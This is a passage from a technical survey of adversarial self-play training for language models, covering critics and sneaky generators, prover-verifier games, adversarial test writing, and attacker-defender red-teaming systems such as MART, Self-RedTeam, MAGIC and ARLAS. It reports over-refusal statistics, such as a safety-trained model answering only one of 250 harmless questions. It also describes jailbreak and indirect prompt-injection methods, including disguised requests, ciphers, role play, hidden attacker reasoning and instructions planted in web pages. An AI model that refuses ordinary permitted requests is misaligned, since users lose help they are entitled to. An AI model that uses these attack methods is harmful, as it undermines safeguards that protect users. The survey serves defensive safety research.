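When a second experiment replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, FactScore fell to 0.607, just below the untrained model's 0.619. All the information about what is true comes from the validator, and the contest only determines which claims the validator checks. But the validator does not have to be perfect. The reference solutions in the programming experiment came from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, one of the two models the experiment was meant to improve. They passed 99.7% of the dataset's tests, some of which were wrong.

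### Training a critic on planted errors

Sometimes the goal is to train the critic itself. A critic that can find the wrong step in a mathematical argument would be useful to any model that writes such arguments, but people would have to label a great many steps to train one. *SPC* (Self-Play Critic; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) produces the labels with a game. The critic plays against a "sneaky generator", which tries to write wrong steps that look right. Both begin as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned for their roles on steps that people had already labelled.

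The game starts from a correct solution by another model, the solver. The sneaky generator chooses one of five kinds of error and rewrites one step to contain it. The solver then tries to finish the problem several times from each version of the step. The altered step counts as wrong only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered one. If the step passes this test, the critic reads the solution up to that point and judges the step. The winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser −1. The critic also has to judge correct steps, so it can't win by rejecting everything.

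The solver's attempts are only a proxy for a validator. They miss any wrong step from which the solver can recover, and they could in principle count a correct but unhelpful step as wrong. The game still depends on them. When Chen and colleagues stopped penalising the sneaky generator for changes that did no damage, only 12.1% of its steps derailed the solver, compared with 33.6% with the penalty and 21.5% before it had played any games.

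On ProcessBench, a collection of solutions whose errors people have marked, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after one round of games and to 77.7% after two. The second gain depended on which critic the updated sneaky generator played. It beat the updated critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered accuracy to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues got the improvement by matching it with the original critic, which it beat 32.5% of the time.

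The trained critic can supervise a solver. The solver writes one step at a time and retries any step the critic rejects, up to five times. Combined with a majority vote over five solutions, this raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on 500 competition problems from 82.0% to 85.2%. On the 2024 AIME, a much harder exam, the score rose from 16.7% to 23.3%, a gain of only two problems out of 30.

### Prover-verifier games

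The sneaky generator has a forerunner at OpenAI, where Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted solutions that were both correct and easy to check (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*). Training a model only to answer school mathematics problems correctly raised its accuracy, but people given 45 seconds per solution became worse at judging whether its solutions were right.

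The game has a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover is instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. It earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. A solution counts as correct if it reaches the problem's known answer. In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then trains against that verifier. Both models restart from their original weights in the next round, so only the growing collection of solutions carries over.

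The game has two aims. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Unlike RLAC's generator, which faces only an adversary that looks for its errors, the helpful prover must also distinguish itself from an equally capable deceptive prover, which gives it an incentive to write clearly.

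Over the rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to find convincing wrong solutions, and its errors became subtler. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often, but not as often as those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap in accuracy a legibility tax.

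The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

### Program writers against test writers

A model that writes tests can act as the adversary of a model that writes programs. Each test consists of an input and the output that a correct program should give. The test writer can easily cheat by giving a wrong output. For example, a test that lists 2, 1 as the result of sorting 2, 1 will fail every correct program. Most systems guard against this by running each test on a reference solution and ignoring any test that the reference solution fails.

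*Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) alternates between training a test writer and a program writer. Suppose the test writer produces five tests, three of which are valid because they agree with the reference solution, and the program writer produces six programs. If four of the programs fail at least one valid test, the test writer's discrimination reward is 4/6, or 0.67. It also gets a validity reward for the share of its tests that are valid, with a minimum number of tests so that one trivial test is not enough. A program's reward is the share of valid tests it passes. After training, the program writer did about as well as one trained on the dataset's own tests. A 4-billion-parameter test writer produced better tests than GPT-4.1.

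That test writer is given the problem but not the program. Access to the program should help it find specific bugs, but if one model plays both roles, it may start to write weak tests, since it regains the lost reward by passing them. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two separate models and gives the test writer the program. It also keeps a "Mistake Book" of the tests that earlier programs failed. Half of a program's reward comes from these old tests, and the test writer gets more reward when its new tests are harder than the old ones.

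For a 1.5-billion-parameter program writer, the average score on three benchmarks rose from 51.2 to 57.0. Training on human-written tests gave 56.2, and having one model play both roles without seeing the programs gave 55.9. Hiding the program from the test writer lowered the result to 55.0, and removing the Mistake Book lowered it to 55.8. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the lead over human-written tests shrank to 0.35 points. The main benefit is therefore probably that nobody has to write the tests, although each problem still needs a reference solution. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) makes a similar point about Lee and colleagues' system and about a cooperative one that needs correct tests instead. The cooperative system, described in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rewards tests that separate correct programs from incorrect ones,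 because rewarding any test that correct programs pass would encourage trivial tests.

Huang, Yu and Wei (2026), in *ACE*, avoid needing the reference solution by having the adversary write only inputs. A program fails if it crashes or never finishes, so detecting a failure doesn't require knowing the right output. The adversary learns to write inputs that break some programs and not others. If an input breaks all of them, the training procedure discards it as probably invalid, which may also remove some of the hardest valid tests. This check misses programs that finish normally but return the wrong answer, so the method still uses the dataset's own tests to choose which programs to train on. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems, from 32.4% to 37.5%.

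A test writer can also learn against an opponent that stays fixed. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGen*, sample programs from a fixed model and select those that pass the test writer's current test but fail the human-written ones. They avoided asking for deliberately faulty programs because they worried that such bugs would be unlike natural ones. Their 7-billion-parameter test writer exposed the bug in 37.0% of cases, compared with 16.2% for an earlier model trained on a fixed collection of faulty programs.

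*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write both programs and tests. The model first learns to write valid tests, then learns to write tests that particular faulty programs fail, because a small model that starts with the harder task gets almost no reward. The reward for programs depends only on the dataset's tests, so the model gains nothing by writing weak tests. After training, the model writes several programs and a set of tests for each problem, then picks the program that passes the most tests. On TACO, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of problems with one program and 35.4% by choosing among 16.

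Xu and colleagues also prove when such a choice is reliable. Let α be the chance that a test is invalid, and δ the chance that a valid test catches a given wrong program, taking the wrong program that is hardest to catch. With *N* programs, at least one of them correct, and *K* independent tests, the chance of picking a wrong program is at most

$$(N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}$$

With 16 programs and 64 tests, a difference of 0.5 between δ and α limits this chance to 0.5%. With 16 tests, the number used in the TACO experiment, the formula gives a guarantee only if the difference exceeds 0.58.

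The same contest now extends to whole software projects, where one player introduces bugs and the other repairs them. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model plays both roles. When simply asked for bugs, the model made superficial one-line changes that taught it little. Having it remove large pieces of code worked better. Training on newly made bugs also beat training only on bugs from earlier rounds. *SWE-growth* (2026) separates the two roles and has a frozen teacher model attempt the same repairs, presumably to show which bugs are hard but still fixable.

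### Which model is worth keeping

These systems use similar contests to produce different things.

| System | One side earns reward for | The other side earns reward for | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAC* | Answers in which the critic finds no real error | Naming a real error | Generator |
| Chen and colleagues | Judging steps correctly | Wrong steps that the critic accepts | Critic |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Scoring correct solutions above incorrect ones | Convincing solutions, correct or incorrect depending on the role | Helpful prover and verifier |
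| Lee and colleagues | Programs that pass valid tests | Valid tests that programs fail | Test writer |
| Wang and colleagues | Programs that pass new and old tests | Valid tests that are harder than the old ones | Both models |
| Huang and colleagues | Programs that pass the dataset's tests and don't crash | Inputs that crash some programs | One model, used to write programs |
| Li and colleagues | Valid tests that expose a bug | Nothing, because the program writer is fixed | Test writer |

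A critic used only to train a generator has to keep finding that generator's errors throughout training, while one that people will use afterward has to find errors that no adversary planted. Chen and colleagues' critic finds such errors to some extent. Although it trained on short solutions, its accuracy on DeltaBench, which contains the long reasoning of other models, rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

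If both models are kept after training, the test writer can choose among the program writer's attempts. Wang and colleagues tried this with their 3-billion-parameter models. The trained program writer averaged 66.2% alone and 67.8% when the trained test writer chose among its programs. With an untrained test writer choosing, the average was 67.5%, so most of the improvement came from having several programs to choose from.

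## How does a model learn from an attacker that writes its prompts?

An attacker writes its own prompts, so it can search for the requests that its opponent, the defender, handles worst. A critic can only find mistakes in answers to prompts that someone else wrote. Most research on attackers is about safety, where the attacker wins if the defender helps with something harmful or says something abusive. A classifier or another language model usually judges the result.

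### Taking turns

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. People used to do most of this work on language models by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model, the attacker, write questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot while a classifier flagged the offensive replies. When they prompted the attacker for a list of questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as the reward, raised this attack success rate (the share of attacks that cause the intended failure) to over 40%. But 78% of the trained attacker's questions contained the same word, because it had settled on one kind of question that worked. A stronger KL penalty kept the questions more varied but made them less effective.

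Perez and colleagues left the chatbot as it was. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, added the other half of the loop and repeated it. Their attacker and defender both started from a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and each round had four steps:

1. The attacker reads prompts that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones.
2. The defender answers them, and two reward models score the answers for safety and helpfulness.
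3. The attacker trains on the new prompts that drew unsafe answers.
4. The defender trains on those of its own answers that scored well on both counts.

| Unsafe answers to | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts written by people | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| The attacker's newest prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The attacker kept up for two rounds and then fell behind. Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because so few attacks still worked that little training data remained. The improvement was probably smaller than the first row suggests, since the same reward model selected the training answers and graded the test. Human annotators found that unsafe answers fell from 17.2% to 8.0%.

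### Why each side overfits

Suppose attack A works 40% of the time against a frozen defender, and attack B works 30% of the time. An attacker that uses them equally succeeds 35% of the time, and can raise that to 40% by using only A. Mixing attacks helps only against a defender that can respond, which a frozen one can't. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the same tendency in attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which overfit to the reward and repeat nearly identical attacks.

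The defender then trains on many examples of A. It may learn to recognise A very well, but B, which the attacker has stopped writing, still works 30% of the time. Ge and colleagues tested fixed attacks, which an optimisation program had prepared in advance. These drew the most harmful answers of any method in the first round, but became much less effective once the defender had been retrained.

One way to keep the attacker from overusing the same attack is to reward variety. Beutel and colleagues use a language model to generate many different goals, each with its own test of success, and train the attacker to pursue whichever goal it is given. They also reward it for attacks that differ in style or tactics from its earlier attempts. Another way is to train the defender at the same time, so that an overused attack soon stops earning rewards.

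### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, the system of Liu and colleagues, takes the second route with a single model that plays both sides. It starts from 26,000 plain requests, half of them harmful and half harmless, from a dataset called WildJailbreak. Half of each kind go straight to the defender. The other half serve as seeds for the attacker, and a round with a seed runs as follows:

1. In the attacker's role, the model rewrites the seed. It tries to disguise a harmful request, or to make a harmless one look suspicious without making it harmful.
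2. In the defender's role, the same model answers the rewritten prompt.
3. A classifier, WildGuard, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.
4. The training program works out a reward for each role and updates the weights that the two roles share.

In both roles, the model writes out its reasoning before it produces its text. The opponent can't see this reasoning, so an attacker can plan how to disguise its prompt without revealing the plan.

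The game has two main rewards. The harm reward is positive for the defender if its response is harmless and negative otherwise. The refusal reward is positive if the defender refuses a harmful prompt or complies with a harmless one, and negative otherwise. The attacker gets the opposite of both. There are also smaller rewards for correct formatting and for staying faithful to the seed. The table counts each main reward as one point and assumes that complying with a harmful prompt produces a harmful response.

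| Prompt | Response | Harm reward | Refusal reward | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Complies | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Complies | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |

If every prompt were harmful, a defender that refused everything would score the maximum of 2 in every round. When half the prompts are harmless, that defender averages only 1, while one that can tell the two kinds apart still averages 2. Without the attacker's rewritten harmless prompts, the defender could do well by refusing anything that looked suspicious.

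Safety training can lead to over-refusal. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with LLM-LAT, a defence that disturbs a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. The resulting model refused 99.8% of a set of toxic requests but answered only one of 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

### Updating two roles at once

Since both roles share one set of weights, their rewards could easily interfere with each other. Like GAD, Self-RedTeam measures each reward against an average and a standard deviation, but it calculates these separately for each role. Suppose the defender wins three rounds out of four. Its rewards are 2, 2, 2 and −2, and the attacker's are −2, −2, −2 and 2. If the program pooled all eight, the average would be 0 and the standard deviation 2, so the successful attack would count as +1 and each failed attack as −1. With the attacker's own average of −1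 and standard deviation of 1.73, the successful attack counts as +1.73 and each failed attack as −0.58, which gives the rare successful attack more influence on what the attacker learns. Liu and colleagues found the separate calculation particularly important for good performance.

The game alone also damages the model's ordinary abilities. After self-play, Qwen2.5-14B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow everyday instructions, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues therefore add ordinary fine-tuning on 30,000 harmless prompts, with answers and reasoning written by the original model. This raised the win rate to 38.1% but reversed some of the safety gains. The model gave harmful responses to 37% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, compared with 27% without the extra fine-tuning.

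### How much safer the models become

Liu and colleagues trained five models, including a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed. The results below are for models with the extra fine-tuning, tested on disguised prompts from WildJailbreak that were not used in training.

| Model | Successful attacks, before | After | Harmless prompts answered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
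| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 48.9% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 37.2% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 21.4% | 98.4% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | 99.1% | 24.0% | 99.2% | 80.6% |

These are large improvements, though almost half of the attacks on Qwen2.5-7B still succeed. The two Llama models became the hardest to attack and also lost the most on harmless prompts.

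To measure how much the attacker contributed, Liu and colleagues trained other defenders by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts, with the same extra fine-tuning as the self-play defenders. For Qwen2.5-14B, 50.5% of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the statically trained defender, compared with 37.2% against the self-play defender. The static defender had quickly become almost perfect on its training prompts, so its success in training was little evidence that it could handle prompts in other forms.

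The advantage of self-play was much smaller elsewhere. On DAN, another collection of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the static defender was ahead by less than one percentage point for each of the four models that started with their safety training intact. On the disguised prompts of HarmBench, self-play was ahead for two of those models and slightly behind for the other two. Self-play may have helped most on WildJailbreak because the seeds came from that dataset, whose disguised prompts are themselves rewritten versions of plain requests.

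The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of an attacker that keeps changing. The static defenders appear to have trained only on plain requests, while the self-play defenders also trained on disguised ones, so some of the benefit could come from the disguised prompts themselves. Training a defender against a frozen attacker would have separated the two effects.

Without the extra fine-tuning, self-play took 44% to 48% longer than static training, roughly in line with the 50% more training examples the attacker supplied. With the fine-tuning, the two methods took about the same time for Llama-3.1-8B (just over three and a half hours on four GPUs), and self-play took about 15% longer for Qwen2.5-7B.

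Liu and colleagues also tried attack programs that adapt to the model's replies. One of them, PAIR, keeps revising a single prompt until it works. Self-play reduced its success rate by between 39% and 51% for the three Qwen models. X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, was much harder to stop, and still succeeded in 62–80% of cases, down from 76–88%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell only from 88% to 80%, a difference of four of the 50 harmful behaviours tested. The training game lasts a single turn, so the defender never practised against attacks spread over several turns.

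### Does a moving target keep attacks varied?

If the defender learns to stop any attack that becomes too common, the attacker should have to vary its attacks. Liu and colleagues tested this by training another attacker against a frozen defender. GPT-4o then sorted about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against the frozen defender used its most common tactic 86.3% of the time, compared with 29.8% for the self-play attacker.

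The entropy *H* of the distribution over tactics measures their spread. An attacker that used *n* tactics equally often would have an entropy of log₂ *n*, so 2^*H* gives the effective number of tactics. The entropy was 0.90 with the frozen defender and 2.20 with self-play, or about 1.9 and 4.6 effective tactics.

But a changing opponent is apparently not enough on its own to keep attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues removed the hidden reasoning, the self-play attacker's prompts became less varied than those of the attacker with a frozen opponent. The defenders trained on these less varied attacks still did well. Without the extra fine-tuning, 30.8% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter defender trained without reasoning, compared with 27.2% against the one trained with it and 51.4% against a static defender. Varied attacks may matter less for the defender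 than expected, at least on this test. For the Llama models, the reasoning mattered for answering harmless prompts. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that look suspicious.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also trained an attacker and a defender together, and the attacker's prompts became less varied over time. Two recent techniques for preventing this did not solve it. Their system differs from Self-RedTeam in its update rule, its rewards and its use of two separate models, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the loss of variety.

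### One model or two

Using one model for both roles takes less memory than using two. Liu and colleagues also argue that a model attacking itself will find its own weaknesses, whereas a separate attacker might lead the defender to overfit to that attacker's patterns. But what the model learns in one role can affect its behavior in the other. Llama-3.1-8B refused to write the attack in 25% of the rounds that Liu and colleagues sampled, compared with about 0.1% or less for the Qwen models. The finished defender has also been trained extensively to write attacks, so Liu and colleagues recommend deploying it with extra safeguards.

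When the attacker and defender are separate models, researchers usually freeze one while training the other. *MAGIC* (2026) freezes the attacker while the defender trains on an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests, then freezes the defender while the attacker trains. Because an ordinary chat model makes a poor attacker, *MAGIC* first trains its attacker on a collection of known attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues also give the attacker a head start, since otherwise the defender would dominate. They found that models without safety training are not automatically good attackers, which suggests that attacking takes skill as well as a willingness to do harm.

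Their attacker can hold a conversation, reading each of the defender's replies before it writes the next prompt. GPT-4.1 scores every reply from 0 to 1 for how far it serves the harmful aim. If a reply scores 0.2, the attacker gets 0.2 for that turn and the defender gets 0.8. Rewarding each turn separately shows the attacker which prompts worked. The attacker also gets a reward for prompts that are coherent and stick to the aim. On harmless requests, the defender's reward is a helpfulness score, which again stops it from refusing everything. *GPT-Red* (2026) applies self-play to red teaming on a larger scale, with an attacker that trains against several models.

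### Agents that read hostile text

A language model that works as an agent, browsing websites or handling email, also reads text that its user didn't write. An attacker can hide instructions for the agent in a web page or a message, which is called an indirect prompt injection. The defender must ignore the planted instructions and still finish the user's task.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns this problem into a game called ARLAS. The agent gets a task on a simulated website, along with some invented private details about its user. At every step, the attacker adds text to the page and the agent chooses an action. If the agent enters any of the private details, the attacker gets 1 and the agent gets −1. If the agent completes the task, the rewards are reversed. If it fails or runs out of steps, both get −1, so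 the attacker isn't rewarded for merely obstructing the agent. Both models first learn to imitate successful rounds played by larger models, because without this training they would win too rarely to learn much from the game.

If the newest agent trains only against the newest attacker, the two can cycle through the same strategies, like the players in the game of dates and places, because the agent forgets how to resist attacks that the attacker has stopped using. In ARLAS, the agent therefore plays against attackers drawn at random from all the versions saved so far. After ten rounds of training, only about a tenth of its games are against the newest one. The attacker always plays against the newest agent, so it gains nothing from attacks that work only on older ones. Training against old attackers serves the same purpose as keeping old answers in a discriminator's training data.

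Wang and colleagues compared several ways of training Gemma 3 12B by testing the resulting models on AgentDojo, a benchmark whose tasks and attacks were not used in training. The results for each trained version are averaged over three runs.

| Training | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| Tasks only, no attacker | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Attacker with frozen weights that revises failed attacks | 6.5% | 25.7% |
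| Learning attacker, newest version only | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| ARLAS, all past attackers | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| SPAG, an earlier self-play method | 5.4% | 26.2% |

Wang and colleagues compared training against a learning attacker with training against a frozen one, a comparison missing from Liu and colleagues' experiments. The learning attacker led to no better results unless the agent also faced the attacker's earlier versions, as it does in ARLAS. On new tasks from the training environment, training against a frozen attacker and against only the newest attacker also worked about equally well, and ARLAS did better than both. Earlier attackers may not be essential, though. Wang and colleagues adapted SPAG, which pairs only the newest models, to the same game, and it matched ARLAS on AgentDojo. SPAG's different learning objective may explain this result.

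These differences are all small because even the untrained agent seldom fell for the attacks. With Qwen3 14B, which was harder to fool, ARLAS lowered the attacks' success rate only from 1.6% to 1.4%. In the training environment, where the attacks were stronger, each version of the agent resisted any given attacker better than the previous version did. But the attacker improved faster, so when Wang and colleagues matched each agent with the attacker from the same stage of training, the share of successful attacks rose over time.

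They also report that the attacks became more diverse during training, but they measured diversity across all the attacks written up to each point. That measure can rise even if each new attacker has only one trick, as long as it differs from the previous attacker's.

*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) lets the attacker control more of the agent's environment. The attacker writes the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results, and can place harmful content in any of them. The agent's reward combines safety with usefulness, and the attacker receives the negative of the agent's average reward on each task. Unlike the attacker in ARLAS, it could therefore increase its reward by setting tasks that are too hard to complete.

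## What would reaching equilibrium guarantee?

Self-RedTeam's trained defenders still complied with many of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts. Liu and colleagues proved that if training reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy alone, the defender would respond safely to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. But they treated the defender's response to each prompt as fixed, and the guarantee is weaker for a model that samples its responses.

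### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is about a simplified version of Self-RedTeam's game. A judge gives each prompt *x* and response *y* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. An unsafe response scores −1. A safe one scores between 0 and 1, depending on how good it is, and a plain refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. Write π_D\*(*x*) for the equilibrium defender's response to *x*. Theorem 1 states that

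$$r\big(x,\ \pi_D^*(x)\big)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every prompt } x$$

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt *x*₀.
2. An attacker that always sent *x*₀ would hold the defender's average score to −1. The equilibrium attacker plays a best response, so it must do at least as well, and the defender's average at equilibrium must also be −1.
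3. A defender that refused every prompt would average 0 against the same attacker.
4. The defender could therefore gain a whole point by refusing everything, so it was not playing a best response and the pair was not at equilibrium.

The theorem guarantees safety only in the sense that the judge's score is not negative. It does not guarantee usefulness, since a defender that refuses everything also meets this condition.

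### How much the theorem assumes

The second step of the proof assumes that the attacker can send any prompt, and the result depends mostly on this assumption. If the defender fails on even one prompt, the attacker can switch to that prompt and win every round. Two models are therefore at equilibrium only if no such prompt exists, which is almost the theorem's conclusion. Nobody could confirm that two models had reached equilibrium without first ruling out every failure.

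By this standard, the trained models are a long way from equilibrium. Liu and colleagues report that the defender's share of harmless responses settled near 100% during training. But an attacker that copied WildJailbreak's disguised prompts would have beaten the trained Qwen2.5-7B 48.9% of the time. Liu and colleagues say the theorem describes a property of an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one.

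The attacker in training also has much less freedom than the proof requires. It can only rewrite requests from a dataset, in a fixed format. Liu and colleagues note that the guarantee covers only attackers that stay within such limits.

The KL penalty restricts the attacker further. Self-RedTeam applies it to both roles, with β set to 0.01. If the reference model would give each token of a 100-token prompt a probability of one in ten, always sending that prompt would reduce the attacker's reward by 0.01 × 100 × ln 10, or 2.3 points. The best and worst scores in the theorem are only 2 points apart, so the attacker would do better to avoid the prompt even if it worked every time. A determined person might still find strange prompts like this one.

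### An equilibrium with a harmful defender

If the defender samples its responses, the same proof shows only that its average score on each prompt is at least 0. This still rules out unsafe responses on prompts where nothing scores higher than a refusal, because a single unsafe response would pull the average below 0. But if a helpful answer scores above 0, the defender can sometimes give a harmful one and still average at least 0.

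An example invented for this report shows how serious this problem can be. Prompt H asks for instructions for building a bomb. Prompt B asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. A good answer to B warns the user, while a harmful one explains how to produce a toxic gas.

| Prompt | Refusal | Helpful answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | None exists | −1 |
| B | 0 | +1 | −1 |

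Suppose the attacker always sends H. The defender always refuses H, but it would answer B helpfully half the time and harmfully the other half. The defender's average score is 0, and neither player can improve on it:

- If the attacker switched to B, the defender would average ½(+1) + ½(−1) = 0. Any mixture of H and B also gives 0, so the attacker gains nothing.
- The defender already gets the highest possible score on H. Changing its answers to B would make no difference, because the attacker never sends B.

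This is a Nash equilibrium, yet half the people who ask about cleaning products would get a harmful answer. A higher rate would break the equilibrium. If the defender gave harmful answers to B 60% of the time, for example, its average payoff on B would be −0.2, and the attacker would switch to B. A defender that always refused B would also be at equilibrium, so the definition allows over-refusal as well as harm.

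### Requiring a best response to every prompt

The defender loses nothing by handling B badly. A stricter kind of equilibrium, the *subgame perfect equilibrium*, applies to games in which one player moves after seeing the other's move. Reinhard Selten proposed it in 1965. It requires the players to play well from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. *MAGIC* applies this to the attacker and defender. Each prompt starts its own subgame, and the defender must give a best response in all of them.

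In the example, the best response to B is to answer helpfully every time, so the defender that does so half the time fails the test, as does the one that always refuses. The attacker still sends H, where the defender scores 0 instead of 1. In both the good equilibrium and the bad one, the attacker sends H and the defender refuses, so a record of the rounds played would not show which equilibrium had been reached.

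The general proof in *MAGIC* is also short. For any prompt, the defender's average score can't exceed the score of the best available response, and it equals that score only if every response the defender might give is among the best. A refusal scores at least 0, so the best response does too, and at equilibrium so does every response the defender might give. The proof therefore rules out each harmful response individually, rather than only bounding the average score.

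A language model can only approximate this, because it normally gives every token a nonzero probability. Suppose its average score on some prompt is within ε of the best possible, and every harmful response scores at least *g* less than the best one. The chance of a harmful response is then at most ε/*g*. With ε = 0.03 and *g* = 3, that is 1%. But ε has to be small on every prompt, and training measures it only on the prompts that come up.

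In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), as in *MAGIC*, the defender solves a separate problem for each prompt. Here each problem has only one solution, so the game has a single Nash equilibrium, which fixes the defender's policy on every prompt. But this stricter equilibrium does not make training more thorough, because the defender still gets no practice at answering prompt B if no one sends it.

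Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out how long it would take to find and repair everything. They assume a fixed list of *N* attacks. In each round, testing finds any given unrepaired attack with probability at least ε, whatever happened before. Every attack found gets repaired by the next round, and repairs last. The probability that any attack still works after *t* rounds is then at most

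$$N(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, 991 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of having repaired them all. In the example, the chance of finding B is zero, so no number of rounds is enough.

A 1% chance of finding each attack is also a strong assumption. If testing finds at most 100 attacks per round and a million are unrepaired, some of them have no more than a 0.01% chance of being found in a given round. The same calculation then gives about 168,000 rounds, unless repairing one attack also stops similar ones. If longer conversations keep making new attacks possible, each attack is eventually repaired, but there may never be a time when all of them have been.

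### Training two models in turn

*MAGIC* trains a separate attacker and defender in turn, freezing one while the other learns. It keeps them separate because opposite goals could interfere with each other in a shared set of weights. Training has four parts:

1. The attacker learns from 440 harmful requests, each rewritten in 20 ways, including role play, misspelling, ciphers and translation. It also learns from 20,000 harmless requests rewritten to look suspicious.
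2. In the defender's turn, the attacker rewrites each request once, the defender writes four responses, and the update favours the above-average ones.
3. In the attacker's turn, the attacker writes four versions of each request, the defender responds to each, and the update favours the versions that did most damage.
4. The two turns alternate every 15 steps, and training stops after 200.

The two main rewards are the same as in Self-RedTeam, but the harm reward is worth one point and the refusal reward half a point. There is no KL penalty.

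The unequal weights matter for the theorem because a defender that gives a harmful answer to a harmless request loses 1 point and gains half a point for not refusing, for a total of −0.5. With equal weights the total would be 0, which would count as safe under the theorem. But the half-point depends on the original request, not the rewritten one, so the attacker can also gain by rewriting a harmful request until it is harmless. The defender then scores 0.5 for answering safely, instead of the 1.5 it would get for refusing.

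The defender's turn is meant to approximate a best response to every prompt, but it covers only the prompts that the current attacker writes. The results were nevertheless much better than Self-RedTeam's on most tests:

| Model | Training | Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
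| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 36.5% | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 25.5% | 44.2% | 98.0% | 90.4% |
| | MAGIC | 2.3% | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 22.8% | 58.3% | 100% | 93.6% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 6.5% | 40.2% | 99.2% | 92.4% |
| | MAGIC | 0.9% | 7.6% | 94.4% | 88.8% |

The comparison probably makes *MAGIC* look better than it is, because Qwen3Guard, the classifier that graded these tests, also supplied *MAGIC*'s training rewards, whereas Self-RedTeam's main models trained with WildGuard. When GPT-4o graded the results of five automatic attack methods against the 7-billion-parameter models, *MAGIC* was ahead on all five, but by only 4 to 12 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the *MAGIC* paper gives WildJailbreak's success rate against *MAGIC* as 14.7% in one table and 28.1% in another. The rate against Self-RedTeam is 21.4%, so which method did better depends on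 the table.

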